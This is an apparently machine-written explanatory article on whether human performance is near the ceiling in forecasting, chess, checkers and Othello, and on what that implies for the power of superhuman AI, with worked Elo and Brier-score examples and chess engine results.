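# Performance ceilings and near-optimal play as limits on the value of greater intelligence

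## The argument that human skill is already near the limit

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, has only 765 different positions, leaving aside rotations and reflections. A child can avoid ever losing by making the first available move on a short list: complete a line, block the opponent's line, make or prevent a double threat, take the centre, take a corner. Two players who do this draw every game, and no opponent, however intelligent, could do better against either of them.

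Some researchers think many of the tasks people care about are a little like this. There is a best possible result, and skilled people already come close to it, so a mind far above the human level would gain little. The idea comes up mostly in debates about how much power an artificial intelligence much more intelligent than its makers would have. The full argument has four premises.

1. Many tasks have a ceiling, meaning the best result that any player or decision-maker could achieve under the rules and with the information available.
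2. At many of these tasks, trained people already perform close to the ceiling. The distance between the best human performance and the ceiling is the headroom.
3. Where there is little headroom, more intelligence buys little.
4. The tasks that give people power over each other and over their surroundings are mostly tasks with little headroom.

If all four are true, a mind far more intelligent than ours would gain only a modest amount of power from its intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes that ceilings exist, but people disagree about whether humans are near them, and whether they are near them at the tasks that bring power.

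### Who makes the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think the important limit on human ability is speed, which is why machines dominate chess and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer. But they argue that most work does not require long calculations at high speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect few real tasks in which AI could "blow past" people. In many other tasks they see a high "irreducible error", the error that remains even for the best possible predictor because the outcome depends partly on chance or on facts nobody has. They think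 people are already close to that limit.

They name two examples, which makes the claim testable. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained people would preferably work in teams and would have simple automated tools. They admit they are somewhat vague about how much to allow for minor human failings, such as a forecaster's poor calibration or a persuader's limited patience. The blogger Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with the pair, called the forecasting prediction a "great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and acknowledged that he had found no decisive refutation of it.

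Forecasters who expect AI to advance much faster replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They agree that some error is irreducible but see "no reason to place this at the human level", because the best human performance keeps improving. An observer would have taken professional pundits for the limit of forecasting in 1980, individual superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts about world events) in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They write that assuming the current champion marks the limit is like clocking the fastest human runner at 25 miles per hour and taking that for the speed of light. They add that evolution on the African savannah did not select anyone for accurate forecasts of elections.

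This is a good reason not to assume that today's champion has reached the limit, but it is a poor guide to how much higher the limit is, since athletes can keep breaking a record for decades by smaller and smaller amounts. The group partly concedes this, and grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example where the room for improvement may not be large.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued in a series of tweets in March 2026 that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people are wrong to picture it as an unbounded quantity like height. The economist Noah Smith quoted the tweets at length in the newsletter Noahpinion. The ratio is roughly the amount of skill a mind gets out of a given amount of experience, and no mind can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. On this view, raising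 intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. Chollet allowed that individual people are not quite at the bound. Machines also have advantages besides intelligence, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but Chollet thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, a limit on a ratio is not a limit on results. Physics caps the efficiency of a heat engine, and people responded by building bigger engines and more of them. Smith makes a similar point while taking the idea of diminishing returns seriously. Companies can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres, and they can use it to collect the unwritten know-how scattered among a factory's employees. It may also be able to exploit regularities in nature too diffuse for any person to hold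 in mind or explain to a colleague. If there are many of those, Smith says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can keep up. The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agreed that intelligence is nothing like height but still thought Chollet "mostly wrong". The image of the ball also leaves open how round the ball is now.

Smith had suggested a version of the same idea a year earlier, with an example that shows how much depends on the task. Smith wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when talking about where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can choose a place for lunch much better than a fairly smart normal person can.

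### Tasks with little headroom and tasks with much

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, tried to sort tasks along these lines in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She was looking for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would overpower humanity, and one possible weakness is that human performance may already be too close to the limit for AI to be vastly better.

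Grace sees little headroom in three kinds of task, which include both very easy and very hard ones. In the first, people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in noughts and crosses or reliably solving a Rubik's cube. In the second, people already get most of the value. Designers still improve the fork, but most of its value is in having a handle with prongs on the end, and Grace puts today's forks at 95% as good as they can be. In the third, better performance quickly becomes intractable, either because mathematicians have established limits on what any computation can do or because the system is chaotic, like the weather.

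The list of tasks with a lot of headroom has four kinds:

- contests, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's;
- tasks where doing the work twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking time is what holds people up;
- tasks where theory suggests that the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet seen, which Grace thought might be true of chess, without knowing;
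- tasks that people do by very inefficient methods.

Arithmetic is the classic example of a task that people do inefficiently. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so someone could have predicted before the first calculator that machines would be much faster. Grace suspects that people use inefficient methods for other tasks too, and admits to thinking about macroeconomics using intuitions about water.

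Zero-sum contests are unusual because in one sense they have no headroom. One side wins only what the other loses, so the total prize never grows. A player can still keep gaining by getting better, as long as the opponent keeps catching up and taking the gains back, so the returns do not diminish as they do with forks. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with everything as it was before. An AI could beat people at such a contest and still get no more out of it than people ever got. That is little comfort to anyone worried about power, because people would still lose the prize to the AI.

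Grace guessed that there is "a lot" of headroom in the domains that matter, but warned that this is not obvious and that, as far as Grace knew, the question was open.

### Perfect play and the Elo rating

In board games the ceiling is defined exactly as perfect play, which never makes the theoretical result of a position worse, such as by turning a draw into a loss. A game is solved when somebody has proved what the result is if both sides play perfectly. Noughts and crosses, for example, has been solved as a draw.

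Perfect play guarantees only the best result obtainable against correct replies. In noughts and crosses, the first player can open in a corner, on an edge or in the centre, and each opening is perfect because each leads to a draw against correct replies. The corner is the best choice against an opponent who replies at random, because only one of the eight possible replies (the centre) saves the draw, compared with four of the eight after either of the other openings. Choosing the corner for this reason is exploitative play, meaning play chosen to score as much as possible against a particular fallible opponent. It carries no theoretical risk here, but in many games exploitative play does. The best achievable result in a contest therefore depends on the opponent.

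Players of chess and many other games measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and call a player's average points per game the expected score. For a player rated *d* points above the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, a lead of 400 to about 0.91, and a lead of 800 to about 0.99. A draw counts as half a win, so 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

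The Elo formula can also convert results into rating gaps. If a strong player draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, the player's expected score is 0.05 per game, which puts the perfect opponent about 510 points higher. If the player drew half the games and lost the rest, the gap would be only about 190 points, and if every game were a draw, it would be zero. Ratings come from games between fallible players, so a rating list doesn't show where the ceiling is. Locating it requires calculating or estimating how those players would score against perfect play.

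### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Forecasting is different because a forecaster can do everything right and still appear wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Take an event with a true probability of 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 has a 70% chance of a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 and a 30% chance of a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Nobody with the same information can expect a lower one. A forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22. For a true probability *p* and a forecast *q*, the general rule is

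expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. Someone who knows nothing about this event and says 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, which is 0.04 more than a perfect forecaster's. The forecaster who said 0.6 has already closed three quarters of that gap.

Poor calibration, for which Narayanan and Kapoor would perhaps allow some slack, looks less minor in this example. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 70% of the time is poorly calibrated, and calibration is the only thing a better forecaster could improve here. Disregarding it therefore leaves no way for a machine to do better.

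The "true probability" here also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a hidden fact makes the event 95% likely half the time and 45% likely otherwise. The average is still 0.7, but a forecaster who learns the fact expects a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21, without reasoning any better than before. Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but produces no new facts. That seems right, though a smarter reasoner may have a better idea of which facts to look for. In a chaotic system, even knowing which facts to look for soon stops helping, because small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in the forecast.

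### Distance, value and power

People who make the argument tend to treat three questions as one, although answering one does not settle the others. The questions are how close humans are to the ceiling, how much the remaining gap is worth, and whether the task matters for power.

A small gap can be worth a lot. If traders believe that the earlier event with a true probability of 0.7 has a probability of only 0.6, a contract paying $1 if it happens sells for 60 cents. A trader who knows the true probability makes 10 cents per contract on average, a return of about 17%, while beating the market's expected Brier score by only 0.01. The total profit depends on how many contracts others are willing to sell at that price, but forecasts, unlike forks, can be near the ceiling and still be worth improving.

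A large gap between human and AI performance can also matter very little for power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Chess programs play far better than any human, but nobody has gained power by owning one. Conversely, a limit on one skill does not rule out large differences in power. The AI Futures Project granted that forecasting may be near some theoretical maximum, but said this was much less plausible for energy generation. A country that could generate many times more energy than its rivals would be more powerful than they are, regardless of how well any of them forecast elections.

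## Draws and perfect play in chess

Nobody has proved what the result of a chess game should be from the starting position, and tablebases hold proven results only for positions with a few pieces left. But Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote about the question in 1889, and since at least then players have mostly agreed that White's advantage from moving first is too small to force a win. If they are right, two perfect players would draw every game, and no player could have an expected score above 0.5 against a perfect opponent.

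Stronger players draw more often, but the draw rate may not be a reliable measure of how close a group of players is to perfect play. By that measure, the best human players would be most of the way to perfect play.

### Draw rates by level

Weak players rarely draw, because one side usually makes a mistake that loses the game. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports games that Stockfish, the strongest engine, played against itself with its strength turned down. The share of draws was 1.1% at a setting of 1320 Elo, 12.8% at 2000, and 16.2% at 2500.

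People draw more often than the weakened Stockfish does at the same nominal rating. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, the economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) analysed 3.9 million games of classical chess, in which each player has at least 90 minutes for the first 40 moves. Between September 2021 and November 2023, equally rated players drew about 29% of their games at a rating of 1700, a typical club level, about 35% at 2000, and about 45% at 2300, around the level of a master. The weakened Stockfish probably draws less because people often agree to a draw in a level position, while the program lowers its strength by sometimes choosing an inferior move.

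The physicist Qi (2026), in *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, gives a draw rate of 65–75% for elite grandmasters in classical chess, but cites no source. The rate varies a lot between events. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match. In 2026 Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa finished joint first in the Sinquefield Cup, one of the strongest tournaments of the year, by drawing all nine of his games, according to World Chess' *Pragg breaks the draw curse to take control at GCT Finals*. But the 2024 championship match had five decisive games. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 6* (2026) reports that in the sixth game of the 2026 match the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, blundered on move 23 and lost to Javokhir Sindarov two moves later.

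The draw rate also depends on what players want, so a high rate can be a sign of caution as well as accuracy. Qi found that draws were much less common than usual in games from March 2026 between players rated at least 2700. Part of the reason was that the games included the Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth far more than a draw because the tournament decides who challenges the champion. Players who are content with half a point can repeat moves until the rules declare a draw, sometimes very early in the game.

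Correspondence chess has the highest draw rates. Players often have weeks for each move, and in most events they may consult engines. About 95% of games between top correspondence players are draws, according to the Harvard statistician Glickman (2025) in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*. The correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share at around 98% in many tournaments. The 34th world championship final began in December 2024. By August 2026 the players had finished 54% of its games, "unfortunately all in draws", according to Tani (2026) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

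Organisers have started looking for other ways to separate the players. In November 2025, 13 of the players began a tournament to test a scoring system for breaking ties. A win counts 5–0, and a draw counts 3–1 in favour of the side with more material left on the board, or 2–2 if material is equal. The need for such a system shows how few chances to win remain at that level from the normal starting position.

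Qi gives a draw rate of 95% for top engines, again without a source. That figure is hard to check against the main engine tournaments because they no longer let engines play freely from the standard starting position.

### Why engine tournaments impose unbalanced openings

The best-known of these tournaments is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), whose two strongest engines meet in a 100-game "superfinal" each season. In the 2018–19 superfinal, Stockfish and the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero drew 81 games, according to the table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, recounts that six seasons later the same two engines had each won only five of the first 70 games. With so few decisive games, a match is a slow and expensive way to find out which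 engine is better.

The organisers impose openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, and each engine plays both sides of every opening. The African Chess Confederation explains that by Season 23 only heavily biased openings could still separate the engines. The person who picks the openings has to choose positions on the border between a draw and a win. The pair of games ends level if the bias is too small, because both games are drawn, or if it is too large (a "busted" opening), because whichever engine has the better side wins.

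These openings greatly reduce the draw rate. In the Season 27 superfinal, Stockfish won 35 games, lost 18 and drew 47 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). In the eight-engine division below the Season 28 superfinal, 59.4% of games were draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 premier division statistics*, 2025). Stockfish beat the engine Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the 2026 superfinal.

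A draw rate of 47% from such positions does not mean that the engines play worse than correspondence players, because if an opening is lost for Black, a win for White is the perfect result. But when Stockfish wins with the good side of an opening and draws with the bad side, at least one engine must have made a move that changed the theoretical result, since the two games began from the same position and ended differently. Stockfish could not have finished 18 points ahead in the 2026 superfinal without many such pairs, so the best engines still make mistakes when the position is difficult enough. Chessdom also noted after Season 28 that each season's Stockfish is "palpably stronger" than the last.

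### How draws compress ratings

Suppose a player wins 10% of games against some opponent and draws the rest. The expected score is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of only 35 points, although the player never loses. If the player wins 1% of games and draws the rest, the lead falls to 3.5 points.

The blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (Intermittent Conjecture, 2019) gives an extreme example in which a perfect player faces an almost perfect one, winning 12 games, losing none and drawing 123,765. The gap in their Elo ratings would be about a thirtieth of a point.

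This became a practical problem in correspondence chess. The ratings of the top players stagnated because nearly every result was a draw, and in 2021 the game's international federation asked Glickman for a new system. Glickman examined 149,731 games in which the players' ratings were exactly 50 points apart and found that draws became steadily more common as the average rating of the two players rose. In the new system, which the federation adopted in 2023, each player has a strength *θ*. Leaving aside who has White, the chances of a win for player 1, a win for player 2 and a draw are in proportion to these three numbers:

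e^(*θ*₁), e^(*θ*₂) and e^(*β*₀ + (1 + *β*₁)(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)/2)

Here *β*₀ sets how common draws are in general, and *β*₁ sets how much the draw rate depends on strength. If *β*₁ is zero and both players improve by the same amount, all three numbers grow by the same factor and the draw rate stays the same. If *β*₁ is positive, the third number grows faster than the other two. Two players whose strengths differ by a fixed amount then draw more often as they both improve, and their scores against each other move towards 0.5. Their Elo ratings would get closer together, even though the difference in strength has not changed.

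A whole population can also improve without any change in its ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the draw rate in classical chess rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly moved. The same two players drew more often. After the pandemic, players rated 2000 had results like those of players rated 2144 before it, and a 100-point rating difference had the effect that 79 points used to have. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suspect that people were learning from better engines, because Stockfish first used a neural network to evaluate positions in September 2020. They had no data on the moves, so this explanation is a guess.

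### Estimates of the rating of perfect play

Although ratings only compare players with each other, people have tried to estimate a perfect player's rating. Their estimates depend heavily on their assumptions.

| Method | What has to be true | Rating of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how badly Stockfish can do | Stockfish scores at least 0.25 against every opponent | 3500 to 4000 |
| Quality of moves | An analysing engine can recognise perfect moves | About 3200 to 3500 from average error |
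| Draw rates of engines | Draws keep rising in a straight line | About 4400 |
| Draw rates of people and engines | Draws keep rising in a straight line | About 5240 |
| Search depth | Each further half-move of search adds as much as the last | About 6870 |
| Comparison with sensible play | One of three sensible moves always keeps the draw | At most about 10,600 |
| Comparison with random play | One of 35 legal moves always keeps the draw | At most about 25,000 |

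Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess cheating and ratings, proposed the first method in the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). Regan calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 0.25 against every opposing strategy. An expected score of 0.25 corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. If Stockfish is top-class, nothing can be rated more than about 200 points above it, which would put the limit in the 3800s. Regan widens this to a "reasonable range" of 3500 to 4000.

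This argument needs no trend line, and it covers all opponents, including one designed only to beat Stockfish. But Regan calls it only plausible that the best engines are top-class, on ordinary hardware and with two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. Regan also requires them to choose their moves a little randomly, because an opponent who could predict an engine's every reply could look for a position in which it errs and steer every game there.

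Regan has also tried to measure perfection from players' moves. The method goes back to *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), which used an engine to evaluate the available moves in thousands of positions from tournament games and compared each player's move with the engine's first choice. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's move 56.3% of the time and lost an average of 0.056 pawns per move, while players rated 2000 chose it 46.1% of the time and lost 0.115 pawns per move. These losses are scaled to give less weight to errors when one side is already far ahead.

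A straight line through those two levels reaches zero error at a rating of about 3360, while the corresponding line for agreement reaches 100% at about 5700. Two apparently sensible definitions of perfection therefore give ratings more than 2000 points apart. Regan found the same conflict in newer data. Complete agreement implied a rating above 5000, while zero error implied 3193 in one set of games and about 3500 in another, where the fit used a curve instead of a straight line.

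Neither figure is reliable. When Regan compared strong engines, they picked the same move in only about 75% of positions, because many positions have several good moves. A target of 100% is therefore too high, and using 75% instead brings the estimate back to between 3500 and 4000. The estimates from average error set the target too low. The engine that did the analysis ran at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, and a player with "zero error" is one that agrees with it. Regan warns that measurements made this way have little resolution above about 3100.

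Other estimates use the fact that draws become more common with strength to predict the rating at which every game would be drawn. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the draw rates of people and engines and got 5237. In *Perfect play*, a discussion on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Lyudmil Tsvetkov, Henk and Kai Laskos considered a similar line for engines alone, which reached 100% at 4400. Laskos had got 4450 by adding up the shrinking gains of a different engine, and thought that the answer lay between 3800 and 5000. Tsvetkov bet on a figure "way above" 6000, because the engines of the time still had so much obvious room for improvement.

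Later guesses from draw rates have tended to be lower. In *Chess is a Draw* (Picado, Laight and Kaufman, 2024), Graham Laight says he had always expected the rating limit to be well over 4000 but began to suspect it was around 3700. Straight-line extrapolation is unreliable if draws quickly become common near the top of the rating scale.

The search-depth estimate relies on a 2013 experiment in which Ferreira had the engine Houdini play 24,000 games against itself while looking between 6 and 20 half-moves ahead. The deepest version had a rating of about 2894, and each extra half-move added about 66.3 points. A typical game lasts about 80 half-moves, so an engine looking that far ahead would see to the end of most games. Adding the points for another 60 half-moves gives a rating of about 6870. This assumes that each half-move beyond the twentieth adds as much as the earlier ones did. If games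 last 128 half-moves, as games between engines did in one large database, the estimate rises to about 10,050.

The last two methods only set upper limits. Suppose a game takes 40 moves and a player chooses each one at random from 35 legal moves, at least one of which always keeps the draw. The player then has at least a (1/35)⁴⁰ chance of drawing against perfect play and earning half a point. By the Elo formula, that puts the player at most about 24,800 points below perfect play. If the player instead chooses at random from three sensible moves, the gap is at most about 7750 points. Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882, is surely better than such a player, so the rating of perfect play is at most about 10,600. These limits are loose because most positions have several moves that keep the draw.

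Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess publisher ChessBase, argued for a rating limit of 4000 in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (August 2026). He reasoned that chess is a draw and that a sufficiently strong player can always steer the game to one. Once a player is that strong, no opponent gains anything from being stronger. This explains well why ratings should level off, but not why they should do so at 4000 rather than 3700 or 5000. One reader replied that extrapolations from engine draw rates around 2010 had given about 3800, and that 3700 now looked closer.

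### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. An upper limit of 25,000 is compatible with an answer of 4000. The others do conflict, and converting them back into game results shows by how much. Take Stockfish's rating as 3650 and assume that it can never beat a perfect player. At each estimate, the Elo formula then implies how often it would manage to draw:

- if perfect play is 191 points higher, as in Regan's limiting case, Stockfish draws half the games;
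- if it is at 4000, about one game in four;
- if it is at 4400, about one game in 38;
- if it is at 5240, about one game in 4700;
- if it is at 6870, about one game in 56 million.

Put this way, the higher figures look hard to believe. Correspondence players spend months looking for ways to beat each other's engines, and they almost always fail. If Stockfish lost nearly every game to perfect play from the normal start, somebody should be finding those wins more often. This evidence isn't conclusive, because both sides use similar engines and may overlook the same moves. Norm Pollock raised a related worry in the Tsvetkov and colleagues thread, saying that engines from the same family draw with each other unusually often because they evaluate positions alike.

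Nobody can directly measure an Elo gap of several thousand points, so the larger estimates are sums of many small gaps. These sums are meaningful if each gap predicts results equally well at every level. But draws shrink the gaps as players get stronger, so a trend measured among weak engines overstates how much the strongest engines can still gain.

The rating scale has no fixed zero. Ratings depend on who plays whom, and engines and people hardly ever play each other in serious games. In 2024 the best engine was rated above 3800 on the blitz list of CCRL, a group that tests engines, and below 3650 on its list for slower games. Uri Blass pointed out in the Picado and colleagues thread that the engine does not play worse when it has more time. Adding 200 points to the best engine's rating to estimate the ceiling therefore gives a different result for each list.

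### Perfect play is not one way of playing

Even with a reliable scale, perfect play would have no single rating, because many different players would count as perfect. A drawn position usually has several moves that keep the draw, as the starting position in noughts and crosses does.

Nobody can build a complete 32-piece tablebase for chess, but a player that had one and picked at random among the moves that keep the draw could never lose. Its first move would be as likely to push an edge pawn as a central one. It would drift into cramped positions and then find the only saving move every time. But it would put so little pressure on Stockfish that it might hardly ever win, and its rating would end up close to Stockfish's. Blass raised this objection with Tsvetkov and colleagues, noting that such a player would not choose the moves that cause Stockfish to blunder. Some people expect that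 even grandmasters would draw nearly all their games against it.

A second player could use the same tablebase but let Stockfish choose among the drawing moves. This player is also perfect, since it never makes a theoretical mistake, but it keeps any small advantages and makes the opponent find harder replies. It would probably score much better than the random player.

Exploitative play might score even better. A player who knew exactly how Stockfish would respond to every move could make a theoretically losing move when Stockfish was going to miss the refutation. This player might often beat Stockfish but lose to the random perfect player, which would find the refutation. The random perfect player mostly draws with Stockfish. Elo ratings can't describe all three results correctly, because a player rated far above Stockfish must also be rated far above anyone who only draws with it.

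Regan's limit applies to all of these players, since a top-class strategy must score 0.25 even against an opponent built to exploit it. The estimates from draw rates instead describe the level at which equal players would stop beating each other.

### Matches at material odds

Chess engines can already play exploitatively at a high level. Since about 2024, volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero to play at odds, starting the game with a piece missing. A side missing a knight, rook or queen is normally lost against a competent player. Every move then loses against perfect replies, so the engine needs moves that lead a human opponent to make mistakes. Sadler observed that in these games playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to do so. Stockfish is stronger than Leela in normal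 chess but does much worse than the specialised version when starting without a queen.

The following results all depend on the time control, which players write as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move. For example, 3+2 is a fast "blitz" game and 90+30 is classical chess.

Giving knight odds, Leela beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at 15+10, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). The best earlier result against grandmasters at that speed was the engine Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses. Leela's next opponent was Awonder Liang, rated 2687. The match started at 10+5, as Kaufman announced in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*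 (2025). All six losses came in the ten games at 3+2, and he won one and drew three of the other four.

More time helps people a lot. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight classical games against Leela at knight odds, and he led 4–3 before the last one, according to a message quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. He could no longer lose the match, but it had not been easy even with an extra knight.

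Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, drew a match against the chess engine Leela at queen odds, meaning that Leela started without its queen. That match was in bullet chess, where players have only a minute or so each. He lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then lost at rook odds too, by 9.5 to 4.5 at 3+2. A rook is worth more than a knight, but it made less difference than Nakamura expected. Against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714, Leela has won 39 rook-odds blitz games, drawn 11 and lost nine.

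The most careful test took place in November 2025 at a chess club in Jerusalem, with prize money for the human players and supervision to prevent cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds. The players had a classical time control of 90+30, while the engine played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on one graphics card. The players' average rating was 2166, and the strongest was an international master rated 2463. The engine won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. A player rated about 2320 would get the same score against these opponents without a handicap, although many of them were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings.

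Everyone who beat the engine in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. Some of those who lost played with 90–92% accuracy. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds engines, estimates that a classical match against them would be fair for an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

The largest handicap that a top player struggled to overcome in these public challenges was a queen in exchange for a knight. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could finish ahead of the engine over 30 consecutive games, and had to extend the time limit to 3+1 because the results were so one-sided. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on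 Lichess* (2026). The engine performed like a player with a blitz rating of about 2580, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

These results partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is the main human weakness in chess. Kaufman estimates that the people who played at rook odds were about 600 points stronger in classical games than in blitz. But the players in Jerusalem had an extra rook and far more time than their opponent, and most still lost. If they lacked speed of calculation, an hour and a half of thinking was not enough to make up for it.

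### A drawn game between equals

Serious matches without odds between leading players and engines have become rare because nobody doubts the result. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that even an early version of Leela, running on a modest graphics card, conceded only four points to a grandmaster in 44 fast games. If engine and human ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 would have an expected score of about 0.012 against an engine rated 3650, equivalent to one draw in about 40 games and losses in the rest. This figure is rough because the two scales may have drifted apart, but leading players need an extra knight for an even contest, so they can expect to score little without one.

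Elite grandmasters draw most of their games with each other but would lose nearly all of their games against an engine, because a mistake affects the result only if the opponent can exploit it. Two grandmasters of similar strength overlook many of the same things, so the game stays level even though neither has played perfectly. The same may be true of two engines in a correspondence game, so even a 98% draw rate doesn't prove that they have reached the performance ceiling.

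Chess is thus a poor example of a task where people are near the limit. The limit is probably very low, since the most anyone can get against a perfect opponent is a draw, but the human champion is still far from able to rely on a draw against an engine.

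## Champions against perfect play in checkers, Othello and chess endgames

Computer scientists have proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw in checkers and Othello. They have no such proof for chess, but tablebases give the proven result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. People can therefore compare a champion's play with perfect play in checkers, Othello and these chess endgames.

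How close human champions come to perfect play varies greatly by game. Marion Tinsley, the best checkers player in history, lost about seven games in 45 years. Takeshi Murakami, the Othello world champion, lost all six games of a 1997 match against the program Logistello.

### Grades of solution

Some solutions reveal only the result of a game, while others also reveal how to get it. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, use three grades defined by the computer scientist Victor Allis:

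- A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved the result from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve it.
- A game is weakly solved when there is also a strategy that achieves this result from the start, whatever the opponent does.
- A game is strongly solved when there is a strategy for every possible position, including those that arise only after mistakes.

The last two grades require a computer to find the moves with reasonable resources. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because a simple search would find the result given unlimited time.

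In Hex, the first player is known to have a winning strategy, but on large boards nobody knows what it is. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides, and exactly one of them always succeeds. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never does any harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy.

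Noughts and crosses is strongly solved, while checkers and Othello are only weakly solved. The difference matters against people because they make mistakes. Takizawa (2026) points out in *Semi-Strongly Solved* that a strategy that guarantees a draw is still a valid weak solution if it misses a win after an opponent's error. Takizawa proposes an intermediate grade, which requires the best move in every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything, and has solved 6×6 Othello to this standard.

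Schaeffer and Lake add a fourth grade, "ultra-strongly solved", for a strong solution that also includes a way to exploit fallible opponents. They consider this difficult in general because what is hard for one opponent may be easy for another.

### How the checkers proof works

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to examine one by one. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. They did this by searching forward from the starting position and backward from the endgame.

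The backward half starts with positions with only one piece, which the piece's owner wins. The computer then looks at every legal move in the positions with two pieces. The player to move wins if any move leads to a position the opponent loses, and loses if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. The computer repeats this until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. It then goes on to three pieces, and so on. The finished database covers all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and takes up 237 gigabytes. The part with up to eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time, and one month when the team did it again in 2001.

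The forward half starts from the opening position. A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good move for Black in each position, but it must cover every reply by White. If the player to move had eight choices on each of 47 successive turns, a full search would cover 8⁴⁷ positions, or about 10⁴², while an ideal proof would need only about 8²³·⁵, or 10²¹.

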